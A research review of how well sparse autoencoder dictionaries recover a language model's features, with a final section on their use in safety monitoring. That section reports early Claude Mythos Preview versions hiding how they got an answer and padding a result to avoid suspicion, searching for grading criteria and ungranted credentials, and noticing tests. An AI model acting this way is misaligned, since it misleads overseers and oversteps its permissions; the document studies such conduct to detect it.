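The Russian supplement improved the score on Russian text by 27 percentage points without changing the score on general text. The general score therefore did not reflect how poor the dictionary was on Russian text.

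Rare concepts can't account for most of this gain. Divided equally among 1,024 latents, it is about 0.026 percentage points each, roughly 2,600 times as much as the one-in-a-million concept in the earlier example. The supplement mainly learned features that are common in Russian, and rare concepts in Russian text are probably still missing.

The choice of text seems to matter more than the two-stage design. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 new latents to the original dictionary and trained only those on the debates, the scores were nearly the same, at 77.4% on the debates and 71.6% on general text. Retraining every latent on the debates raised the debate score to 85.0% but reduced the general score to 51.5%, because the dictionary lost much of what it had learned.

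Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) targeted rare concepts more directly in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with only 9,200 tokens of physics writing, searched a large web corpus for similar text, and fine-tuned a general dictionary for a small Gemma model on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For each latent, they then listed the ten tokens it most pushed the model to predict. The physics dictionary's lists included many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than those of a dictionary fine-tuned on the whole web corpus.

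They also changed the training objective. Instead of the average loss over N tokens, they minimised a tilted loss,

(1/t) × log of the average of e^(t × loss)

which gives more weight to the worst-reconstructed tokens as t increases. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the average is 1.009, but the tilted loss at t = 1 is 3.2. A single bad token now matters. In a small model trained on children's stories, a very large t reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. The method could also direct a dictionary's effort towards massive activations, where the errors can be huge for reasons that have nothing to do with rare concepts.

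Muhamed and colleagues tested dictionaries on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They removed latents related to gender so that the classifier would rely on profession. For the group it classified worst, such as male nurses, accuracy was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with dictionaries fine-tuned on similar biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, nearly closing the gap. Gender is not a rare concept, so this is better evidence that suitable text helps than that fine-tuning recovers rare features.

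Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the initial sample. Five biographies were enough to find the text for the classifier test, but someone had to choose them, so the method can't find a rare feature in a subject that nobody thought to check.

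## Whether good reconstruction shows that the right features were found

Counting the concepts missing from a dictionary makes little sense if its latents aren't features of the network. Researchers usually trust the latents because the dictionary reconstructs activations well. An arbitrary set of directions should do this badly when only a few can be used at a time, so a dictionary that does it well has presumably found the network's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) aims for a dictionary in which every network feature has a nearly identical direction. It also cites experiments and theory showing that reconstruction with a sparsity penalty can recover the features that generated the data.

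The true features of a real language model are unknown, but researchers can make artificial activations from features they chose and test whether a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has found those features.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations in three steps:

1. Draw 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. These are the true features.
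2. For each activation, switch every feature on or off independently, so that about 20 are on.
3. Give each active feature a random strength, and add them all up.

In one version, every feature had the same 0.625% chance of being on. In the other, the chances ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%, which is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real dictionaries.

They trained four kinds of dictionary on these activations: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per activation) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Each had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the correct values for this data. Feature recovery is the share of true features that some latent matches closely in direction, here with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

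When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%.

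Geometry helps explain how the wrong directions can account for so much variance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for 0.35², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. If 20 latents in turn each removed 12% of what was left, only 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, would remain. More would remain in practice, because later latents would remove less and an encoder has to choose all 20 at once. Still, an explained variance of 67% is weak evidence that the directions are right.

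### Why common features come first

In the long-tailed version, the dictionaries recovered almost exclusively the most common features. They had enough latents for all 3,200 features, so a shortage of latents can't be the reason. The most common features occurred on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on one in 316,000. Since their strengths were similar, missing one of the most common features added about 20,000 times as much squared error as missing one of the rarest. Getting a rare feature exactly right therefore reduces the training loss by almost nothing, and using the latent to fit combinations of common features may reduce it more.

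The most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 49% to 58% of the variance, so reproducing them perfectly would not explain 71% of it. The rest of the explained variance must come from latents that match no feature closely, or from latents that are active in place of a feature they don't match.

TopK found only 43% of the features, but the most common 43% account for nearly 99% of all occurrences. If those were the ones it found, it missed very few occurrences. It still explained only 71% of the variance, so most of its error would have come from choosing the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values.

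Recovery is not always low. Korznikov and colleagues tried the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.31 for Matryoshka to 0.64 for TopK. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports 0.90 on a comparable measure for the same benchmark. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on recovery, so reconstruction can be a useful guide to recovery when L0 is fixed.

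Reconstruction error can be badly misleading when L0 varies. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. On average, fewer than two features were present at a time. A TopK dictionary with 13 active latents had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered only 11% of the 22 features. One with 4 active latents had about 34 times the error but recovered all of them. With 13 latents available to reconstruct an 8-dimensional activation, almost any set of directions can give a low error.

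A latent can match a feature's direction yet never be active when the feature is present. Bal found this for 17 of the 22 features in a poorly trained dictionary and 2 of the 22 in a well-trained one. Recovery scores don't measure this failure because they compare the decoder's directions, and the encoder determines when a latent is active.

### Random directions on real activations

Without a list of true features, researchers judge dictionaries for real models by other scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores fall when parts of the dictionary are random. They trained ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions:

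- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder has random weights, so training can adjust only the latents' thresholds and directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text; guessing gives 50%. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering other facts about it.

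| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description, were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions were also competitive.

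No restricted dictionary matched full training on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing. The fully trained dictionary was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons across models and layers, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that starting point. But this explains only part of the result. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the similarity to such a feature could reach only about 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.68.

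Some of the tests are poor at distinguishing frozen dictionaries from trained ones. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained 0% of the variance and still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for a fully trained one. Probing uses labelled examples to pick the best of tens of thousands of latents, and among that many, some random ones will fit a concept by chance.

High scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, but the experiment doesn't show that trained dictionaries have found the wrong ones. A dictionary could contain many true features and still barely beat a random one on tests this easy. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

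### Training the same dictionary twice

If latents correspond to something in the network, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

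Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs off the latents of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

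Some of the latents that failed to match were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single run probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find.

The share depends on how the dictionary is trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training. Older designs that penalize latent values were more repeatable than TopK. More data also helps. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared a Gemma dictionary trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference, although reconstruction was already nearly as good. With 50 million,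 29% matched.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a similar decoder direction, again using a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Some 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of them, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. Training on more tokens, up to 10 billion, reduced this unstable group to about 8%, where it levelled off.

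Unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of related meanings. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed.

The unstable latents changed between runs but lay in much the same region of the activation space. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accurately described the unstable latents in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs describe the same region with different sets of directions. However, the region effectively takes up about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so the agreement is less striking than it would be in a smaller region.

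Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short proof that reconstruction can't choose between such descriptions in a simplified autoencoder. Suppose there is no sparsity limit, and the columns of the decoder W are at right angles and have length one. The reconstruction of x is then WWᵀx. If a rotation Q mixes the columns, the new decoder is WQ, and

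(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Rotating a dictionary, and adjusting the latents to match, can change every direction but leave the reconstruction identical. Sparsity normally rules out most of these rotations, because a rotated dictionary needs more active latents. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), reordering and rescaling the latents are the only changes that leave a sparse autoencoder exactly equivalent, but other changes within groups of latents that are active together may leave it approximately equivalent.

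Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and their latents recurred almost every time. The other twenty all lay in one plane, and their latents recurred only about 25% of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim it produces all of them.

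Repeatability did better than interpretability scores at distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one. When the same team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had descriptions with high scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting repeatability alongside reconstruction loss.

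A latent that recurs across runs may still not be a single feature, because every run may learn one latent for two features that nearly always occur together. Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between those dictionaries are weaker evidence than they appear.

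### Can two runs be used to count all the features?

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking n₁ of them, putting them back, and later catching n₂. If marked fish are as common in the second catch as in the lake, the total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ overlap

where the overlap is the number of marked fish in the second catch. This is the Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture-recapture. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses it to assess computer-generated text, but nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the features in a neural network.

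If two training runs are treated as two catches, the formula does not give a credible count of features, because its estimate depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. For the Pythia layer, with 32,768 latents in each run and 42% shared, it gives 32,768 ÷ 0.42, or about 78,000 features. For the Llama layer, it gives about 437,000. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared runs with different seeds at several dictionary sizes, using embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. The last column of the table applies the formula to the paper's counts.

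| Latents in each run | Latents matched between runs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 558 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 4,707 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 60,133 |

A larger sample should give a more precise estimate of the same total. Here the estimated total grows a hundredfold and is always between 1.1 and 1.8 times the number of latents the researchers chose.

One reason is that both runs favour common features. Suppose a network has 10,000 common features, which every run finds, and a million rare ones. Each run has 20,000 latents and uses the remaining 10,000 for a random 1% of the rare features. Two runs then share the 10,000 common features and about 100 rare ones. The estimate is therefore 20,000² ÷ 10,100, or about 40,000, although the true total is 1,010,000.

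The repeated runs confirm that some features are easier to find than others. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each run, about 1.3% (0.58⁸) of a run's latents would have no match in eight other runs. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of each run's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Unequal chances tend to make the estimate too low, so if they were the only problem, it could serve as a rough lower bound, like Chao1. But failed matches push the estimate up. Matches can fail because a concept, unlike a recaptured fish, may have one latent in one run and several in the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some latents from a larger dictionary added new information to a smaller one, while others could replace latents it already had. It also used a second autoencoder to break latents down into smaller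 parts. Clustering creates the same difficulty for counts of cell types.

The number of matches also depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have directions at right angles but always be active together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly. For example, one run might have a single latent for a concept, while another has two latents with that same direction, one active in questions and the other in statements. Each of the two matches the single latent perfectly in direction, but if they share the concept's activity equally, each has an activity similarity to it of only about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.75 would reject both.

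The usual threshold of 0.7 is a convention, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising it reduced the share of stable latents in every design they tested. A stricter threshold therefore raises the estimated total number of features. Insufficient training also raises it. The formula, applied to the matches in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a total of 50 times the dictionary's size after 5 million tokens and 3.4 times after 50 million.

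Because the errors go in both directions, the result isn't even a reliable lower bound. More runs would not necessarily help. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted much better than one falling to zero. If that pattern held, new runs would keep adding unmatched latents indefinitely. It is more plausible that many unmatched latents reflect how one run divided up the activation space than that they belong to a fixed population.

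The nine runs do support a narrower calculation, similar to the Good-Turing estimate but leaving out one run at a time instead of one cell. About 35% of the latents in a ninth dictionary would be absent from the other eight. This measures the missing mass for latents produced by one training recipe, but it does not measure the missing mass for features of the network.

### When the data determine the dictionary

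Disagreement between runs does not prove that a network has no definite set of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* lists four conditions under which runs with different amounts of data will eventually agree:

- Both runs have the same objective.
- Each run has enough data to represent that objective accurately.
- Training actually finds the best dictionary.
- There is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents.

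Paulo and Belrose blame the third condition, because the training loss has many local optima where a run can get stuck. The results of Korznikov and colleagues also show that the training method matters. When features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them, while three other designs found almost none in the same data.

Peng and colleagues address the fourth condition. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M features, and that the features' directions are different enough for the features to be recovered from the sum. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no different dictionary of the same size can reproduce every activation exactly with K or fewer latents at a time. A smaller dictionary could reproduce every activation exactly only by using at least 2K latents on some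 of them.

Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions, because they leave some variance unexplained and probably have far fewer latents than the network has features. A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. If a dictionary has m latents, a suitable sparsity limit and an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature whose frequency is at least

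C × (the combined frequency of all features after the m most common)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. This is a mathematical reason to expect common features first, but the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of m, so guaranteeing ten times as many takes a hundred times as many latents.

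If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and there are a hundred times as many features as latents, the features beyond the m most common have a combined frequency about 4.6 times that of the most common feature. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless C is below about 0.2. Peng and colleagues report that simulated dictionaries recover far more than the theorem guarantees.

Their experiments support the idea of a stable core. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary tested, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results come from two embedding models, so they are only indirect evidence about the token-by-token activations that most dictionaries describe.

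Some latents in the smaller dictionaries were mixtures. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* franchise, while the 131,072-latent dictionary had separate latents for these. The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep separating mixtures into stable features, but the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell from 92% in dictionaries with 512 latents to 54% in those with 32,768.

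## What the remainder might hide that matters for safety

Researchers who check a language model for dangerous tendencies can search its dictionary for latents about deception, sabotage or evading oversight. Sometimes they find no such latents, or the latents stay inactive while the model works. An argument that this should not reassure them much has four premises:

1. Some safety-relevant features are rare or weak in the data that researchers use to train the dictionary.
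2. Dictionaries omit such features.
3. The omitted features still affect the model's behaviour.
4. Other kinds of inspection would not reveal them.

If all four premises are true, a feature's absence from the dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it. But a premise can be true of one feature and false of another, so the argument is stronger for some dangers than for others.

### Deception in text and the habits of one model

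People often write about deception, so a dictionary trained on general text has plenty of chances to learn it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector that combines 1,598 latents, all with descriptions containing words such as "lie" or "deceit". The detector therefore doesn't lack latents on the subject, but it has clear limits. It caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest responses, but to catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag more than 10% of honest responses. If 100 of 10,000 responses were lies, that setting would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 1,000 honest responses.

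A dictionary may need many latents to include the feature behind a habit that training gave to one particular model. Suppose that a model sometimes hides its own mistakes, and that the feature behind this habit is active in one conversation in 10,000, on 20 of the conversation's 1,000 tokens. The feature is then active on one in 500,000 tokens of that model's conversations. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary trained on those conversations would need about 500,000 alive latents for an even chance of including it. If the conversations made up only 1% of the training text and the feature never occurred in the rest, the dictionary would need about 50 million. A feature of half the usual strength would need roughly four times as many.

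A dictionary can also go out of date. The effects of individual latents on behaviour often changed in the later stages of training Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (April 2026), which describes its safety tests. A dictionary made from one version of a model may therefore fit the next version less well, and it can't contain a feature that the model acquired afterwards.

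On the other hand, a model may need common concepts to act on a rare habit. In a few cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up. One had instructions not to read the database records containing the answer to its task, but a badly written search turned up the answer by accident. The model submitted the number without disclosing how it got it, and widened the confidence interval so the result would not look suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. Anthropic could see what was happening without a latent for this exact habit.

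This reply works best for misbehaviour that involves concepts that would look suspicious in a list of latents, such as secrecy or breaking in. A model that slightly favoured one company's products in its recommendations might use no such concepts.

### What dictionaries keep and what they lose

Searching for latents by label can fail even for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined latents from Google's Gemma Scope while models lied in a game. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most deceptive examples. Of the latents the paper names, only the one for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

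This is weaker evidence of omission than it looks. Software writes such labels by summarising the text on which a latent is active, so a latent labelled "deception" may respond to stories about liars rather than to the model's own lying. The relevant information could also be in latents that nobody checked.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) avoids the problem of labels by training classifiers to detect lies, some on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B and others on the latents of a dictionary for that layer. On most datasets, the classifiers trained on latents did about as well as those trained on activations, or slightly worse. They sometimes did better in one setting, where signs of deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. The dictionary had therefore kept most of the information about lying, regardless of how its latents were labeled.

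The best evidence for omission is a 2025 test by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which classifiers trained on latents did worse than one trained on the full activation at recognising new kinds of harmful request. The training prompts combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request. In the new kinds of prompt, the changed task was to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

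They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear classifier (or "linear probe") on the full activation scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and more than 0.999 on new kinds. The table shows how much the score fell when the probe used only the dictionary's reconstruction.

| Dictionary | Fall on training prompts | Fall on other prompts of the same kinds | Fall on new kinds of prompt |
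|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, as released | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, with further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On new kinds of prompt, a fall of 0.048 means the probe ranked about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, instead of fewer than one in 1,000. On familiar kinds, the reconstruction made the probe misrank only about one more pair in every 550.

Unsuitable training text explains part of the failure. Google had trained the released dictionaries on the chat model's activations for ordinary text formatted as user messages, without the model's own replies. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap between probes on a few latents and the linear probe, but it recovered only about a fifth of what the reconstruction had lost, reducing that shortfall from 0.048 to 0.039.

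Smith and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why probes on a few latents did worse:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, so even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it.
- The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly.
- It may lack some of the relevant directions, which leaves the probe to approximate them with others.
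- It may represent accidental clues in the training prompts as well as it represents the real signs of harm, so a probe has no reason to prefer the real signs.

They think a mixture is likely. Only the missing directions would be omissions in the argument's sense, and the result doesn't show how much those directions contributed.

Some independent evidence suggests that probes can rely on accidental clues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on eight latents at a time and had another language model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar data in two of the three tasks they examined, by 0.024 and 0.052. The other latents had apparently picked up patterns that held only in the training data.

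In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such probes do not test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that probes on a few of a dictionary's latents might generalise no better than ordinary ones even if the dictionary captured everything in the activations. This is a good objection to comparing a few latents with the full activation. It is much weaker against the results in the table, because a dictionary that captured everything would reproduce the activation exactly, and the AUC would not have fallen.

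### When someone has labelled examples

The DeepMind test also counts against the claim that other inspection methods would fail, because the linear probe could detect information that the dictionary had lost. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probe did, and they recommend linear probes as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. They also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed dictionary-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour.

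Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same over a wider range of concepts. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier, or probe, on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They then added dictionary-based probes and used validation data to pick the best method for each task. They picked a dictionary-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, ordinary probes generally did better.

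The dictionaries also did not help when labelled examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found that adding the dictionary did not meaningfully improve average results at any number. Someone with even a few good examples of a dangerous behaviour therefore gains little from a dictionary for detecting more cases of it.

But a probe can only learn the distinction in its labels, and sometimes nobody can label the distinction that matters. Marks gives the example of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its human evaluator believes. The two models give identical answers wherever the evaluator is right. If the evaluator is right 98% of the time, only 2% of answers could distinguish them. If the evaluator also supplied the labels, they would all match the model that reports the evaluator's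 beliefs, so more examples from the same evaluator would not help.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where researchers know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. He attributes about 35% of the value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. One reader doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

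Researchers have no labels for problems they didn't anticipate, so they need a method that works without labels, such as a dictionary. Another is Anthropic's activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic warns that its verbalizer may invent details, but treats a concept as well supported if it keeps appearing in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

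Anthropic used the verbalizer to check whether Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested. In automated test conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this, usually without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Anthropic's probe for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Methods other than dictionaries can therefore reveal things that a model doesn't mention, but these two disagree too much for either to be a dependable check on what a dictionary has missed.

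### Tracing an output back to its causes

A third approach starts from something the model did and works backwards to the latents that caused it. This also shows how much of the cause lies outside the dictionary. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they do this at Anthropic:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs, the components that process each token separately. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
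2. Run the model on one prompt, replace each MLP output with the transcoder's version of it, and add error nodes to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how strongly each token, latent and error node directly affects each later latent and the output. For this step, keep the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, as they were in the original run.
4. Ignore the signs of these effects and rescale them so that the effects on each node add up to one.

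If A is the matrix of rescaled effects, A² contains the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three steps, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other node is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. An error node affects other nodes, but nothing in the graph affects it, so a trace that reaches one can go no further back. Nobody can interpret what an error node contains.

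Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that does not pass through an error node. For one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Shi and colleagues attribute 39% and 63% of influence to error nodes. These figures equal one minus each replacement score, so they probably describe a single prompt and not an average.

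Completeness scores are higher than replacement scores because an error at any step makes the whole path count as incomplete in the replacement score. If 80% of the input at each step comes from known nodes, only 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of errors. At the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 steps, the completeness scores imply replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual scores. The path lengths come from a different example, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that shorter paths account for most of the improvement.

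These percentages measure influence and don't show whether an error node hides anything dangerous. An error node that carries 39% of the influence might contain only routine grammar. The method also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so it counts two effects that cancel each other as if both had mattered.

*Circuit Tracing* describes a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not find out what had activated the refusal latents. Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the transcoder was trained on little such text. But people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts, so a dictionary may do worst on some of the text that safety researchers care about most.

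The companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The transcoder had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present mainly these successes, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

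Some of the other three quarters fail for reasons other than reconstruction error. The method can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another, which is sometimes the main thing that needs explaining. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, for example, the graph showed that the model chose the option it had marked as correct, but not how it had worked out which option that was. The method also misses latents when what matters is that something has switched them off.

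Lindsey and colleagues ran into the problem of absent latents when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems. Latents for a possible rhyme were often active before the line began, which suggests that the model planned the line around its last word. They found such latents in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word. A researcher looking for plans to deceive would face the same difficulty.

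A small error would not guarantee a correct explanation either. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose computation was fully known. A transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

Outside circuit tracing, there is good evidence that the omitted part affects behaviour in general, because reconstructions make predictions worse and the experiments on subject-verb agreement also support this. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) reports a finding more closely related to safety. Behaviour that researchers had suppressed by controlling selected latents could return, mainly through the reconstruction error. The error can therefore hold safety-relevant content, but the finding does not show that models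 ordinarily use it to misbehave.

### Dictionaries in safety assessments

Anthropic now uses dictionaries when it assesses new models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists autoencoder latents, graphs of the kind that circuit tracing produces, and an early form of the activation verbalizer among its practical tools. Two months later, it used a dictionary on a larger scale to monitor the training of Mythos Preview:

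1. Anthropic drew up a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) and awareness of being tested.
2. An automated system generated pairs of texts with and without each concept, and the team used them to find the matching latents. The team also added latents that it had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
3. At intervals, the team sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest value in each one. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a reference set.
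4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team discarded groups in which a latent was active for a dull reason, such as a fictional character's scheming, and read the most worrying of the rest.

This turned up problems. Through a latent for strategic manipulation, the team found a transcript in which the model searched the file system for its grading criteria and found them. They found another transcript because a latent for guilt and shame was active. The model needed to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without a tool for deleting, so it emptied them instead. Anthropic points out that rewarding this could have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

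A latent's label can help researchers find a real problem without establishing what the latent does. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying the latent labeled as unsafe and risky code made the model search less, because it stopped and refused more often. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky action and the sense that the action is bad.

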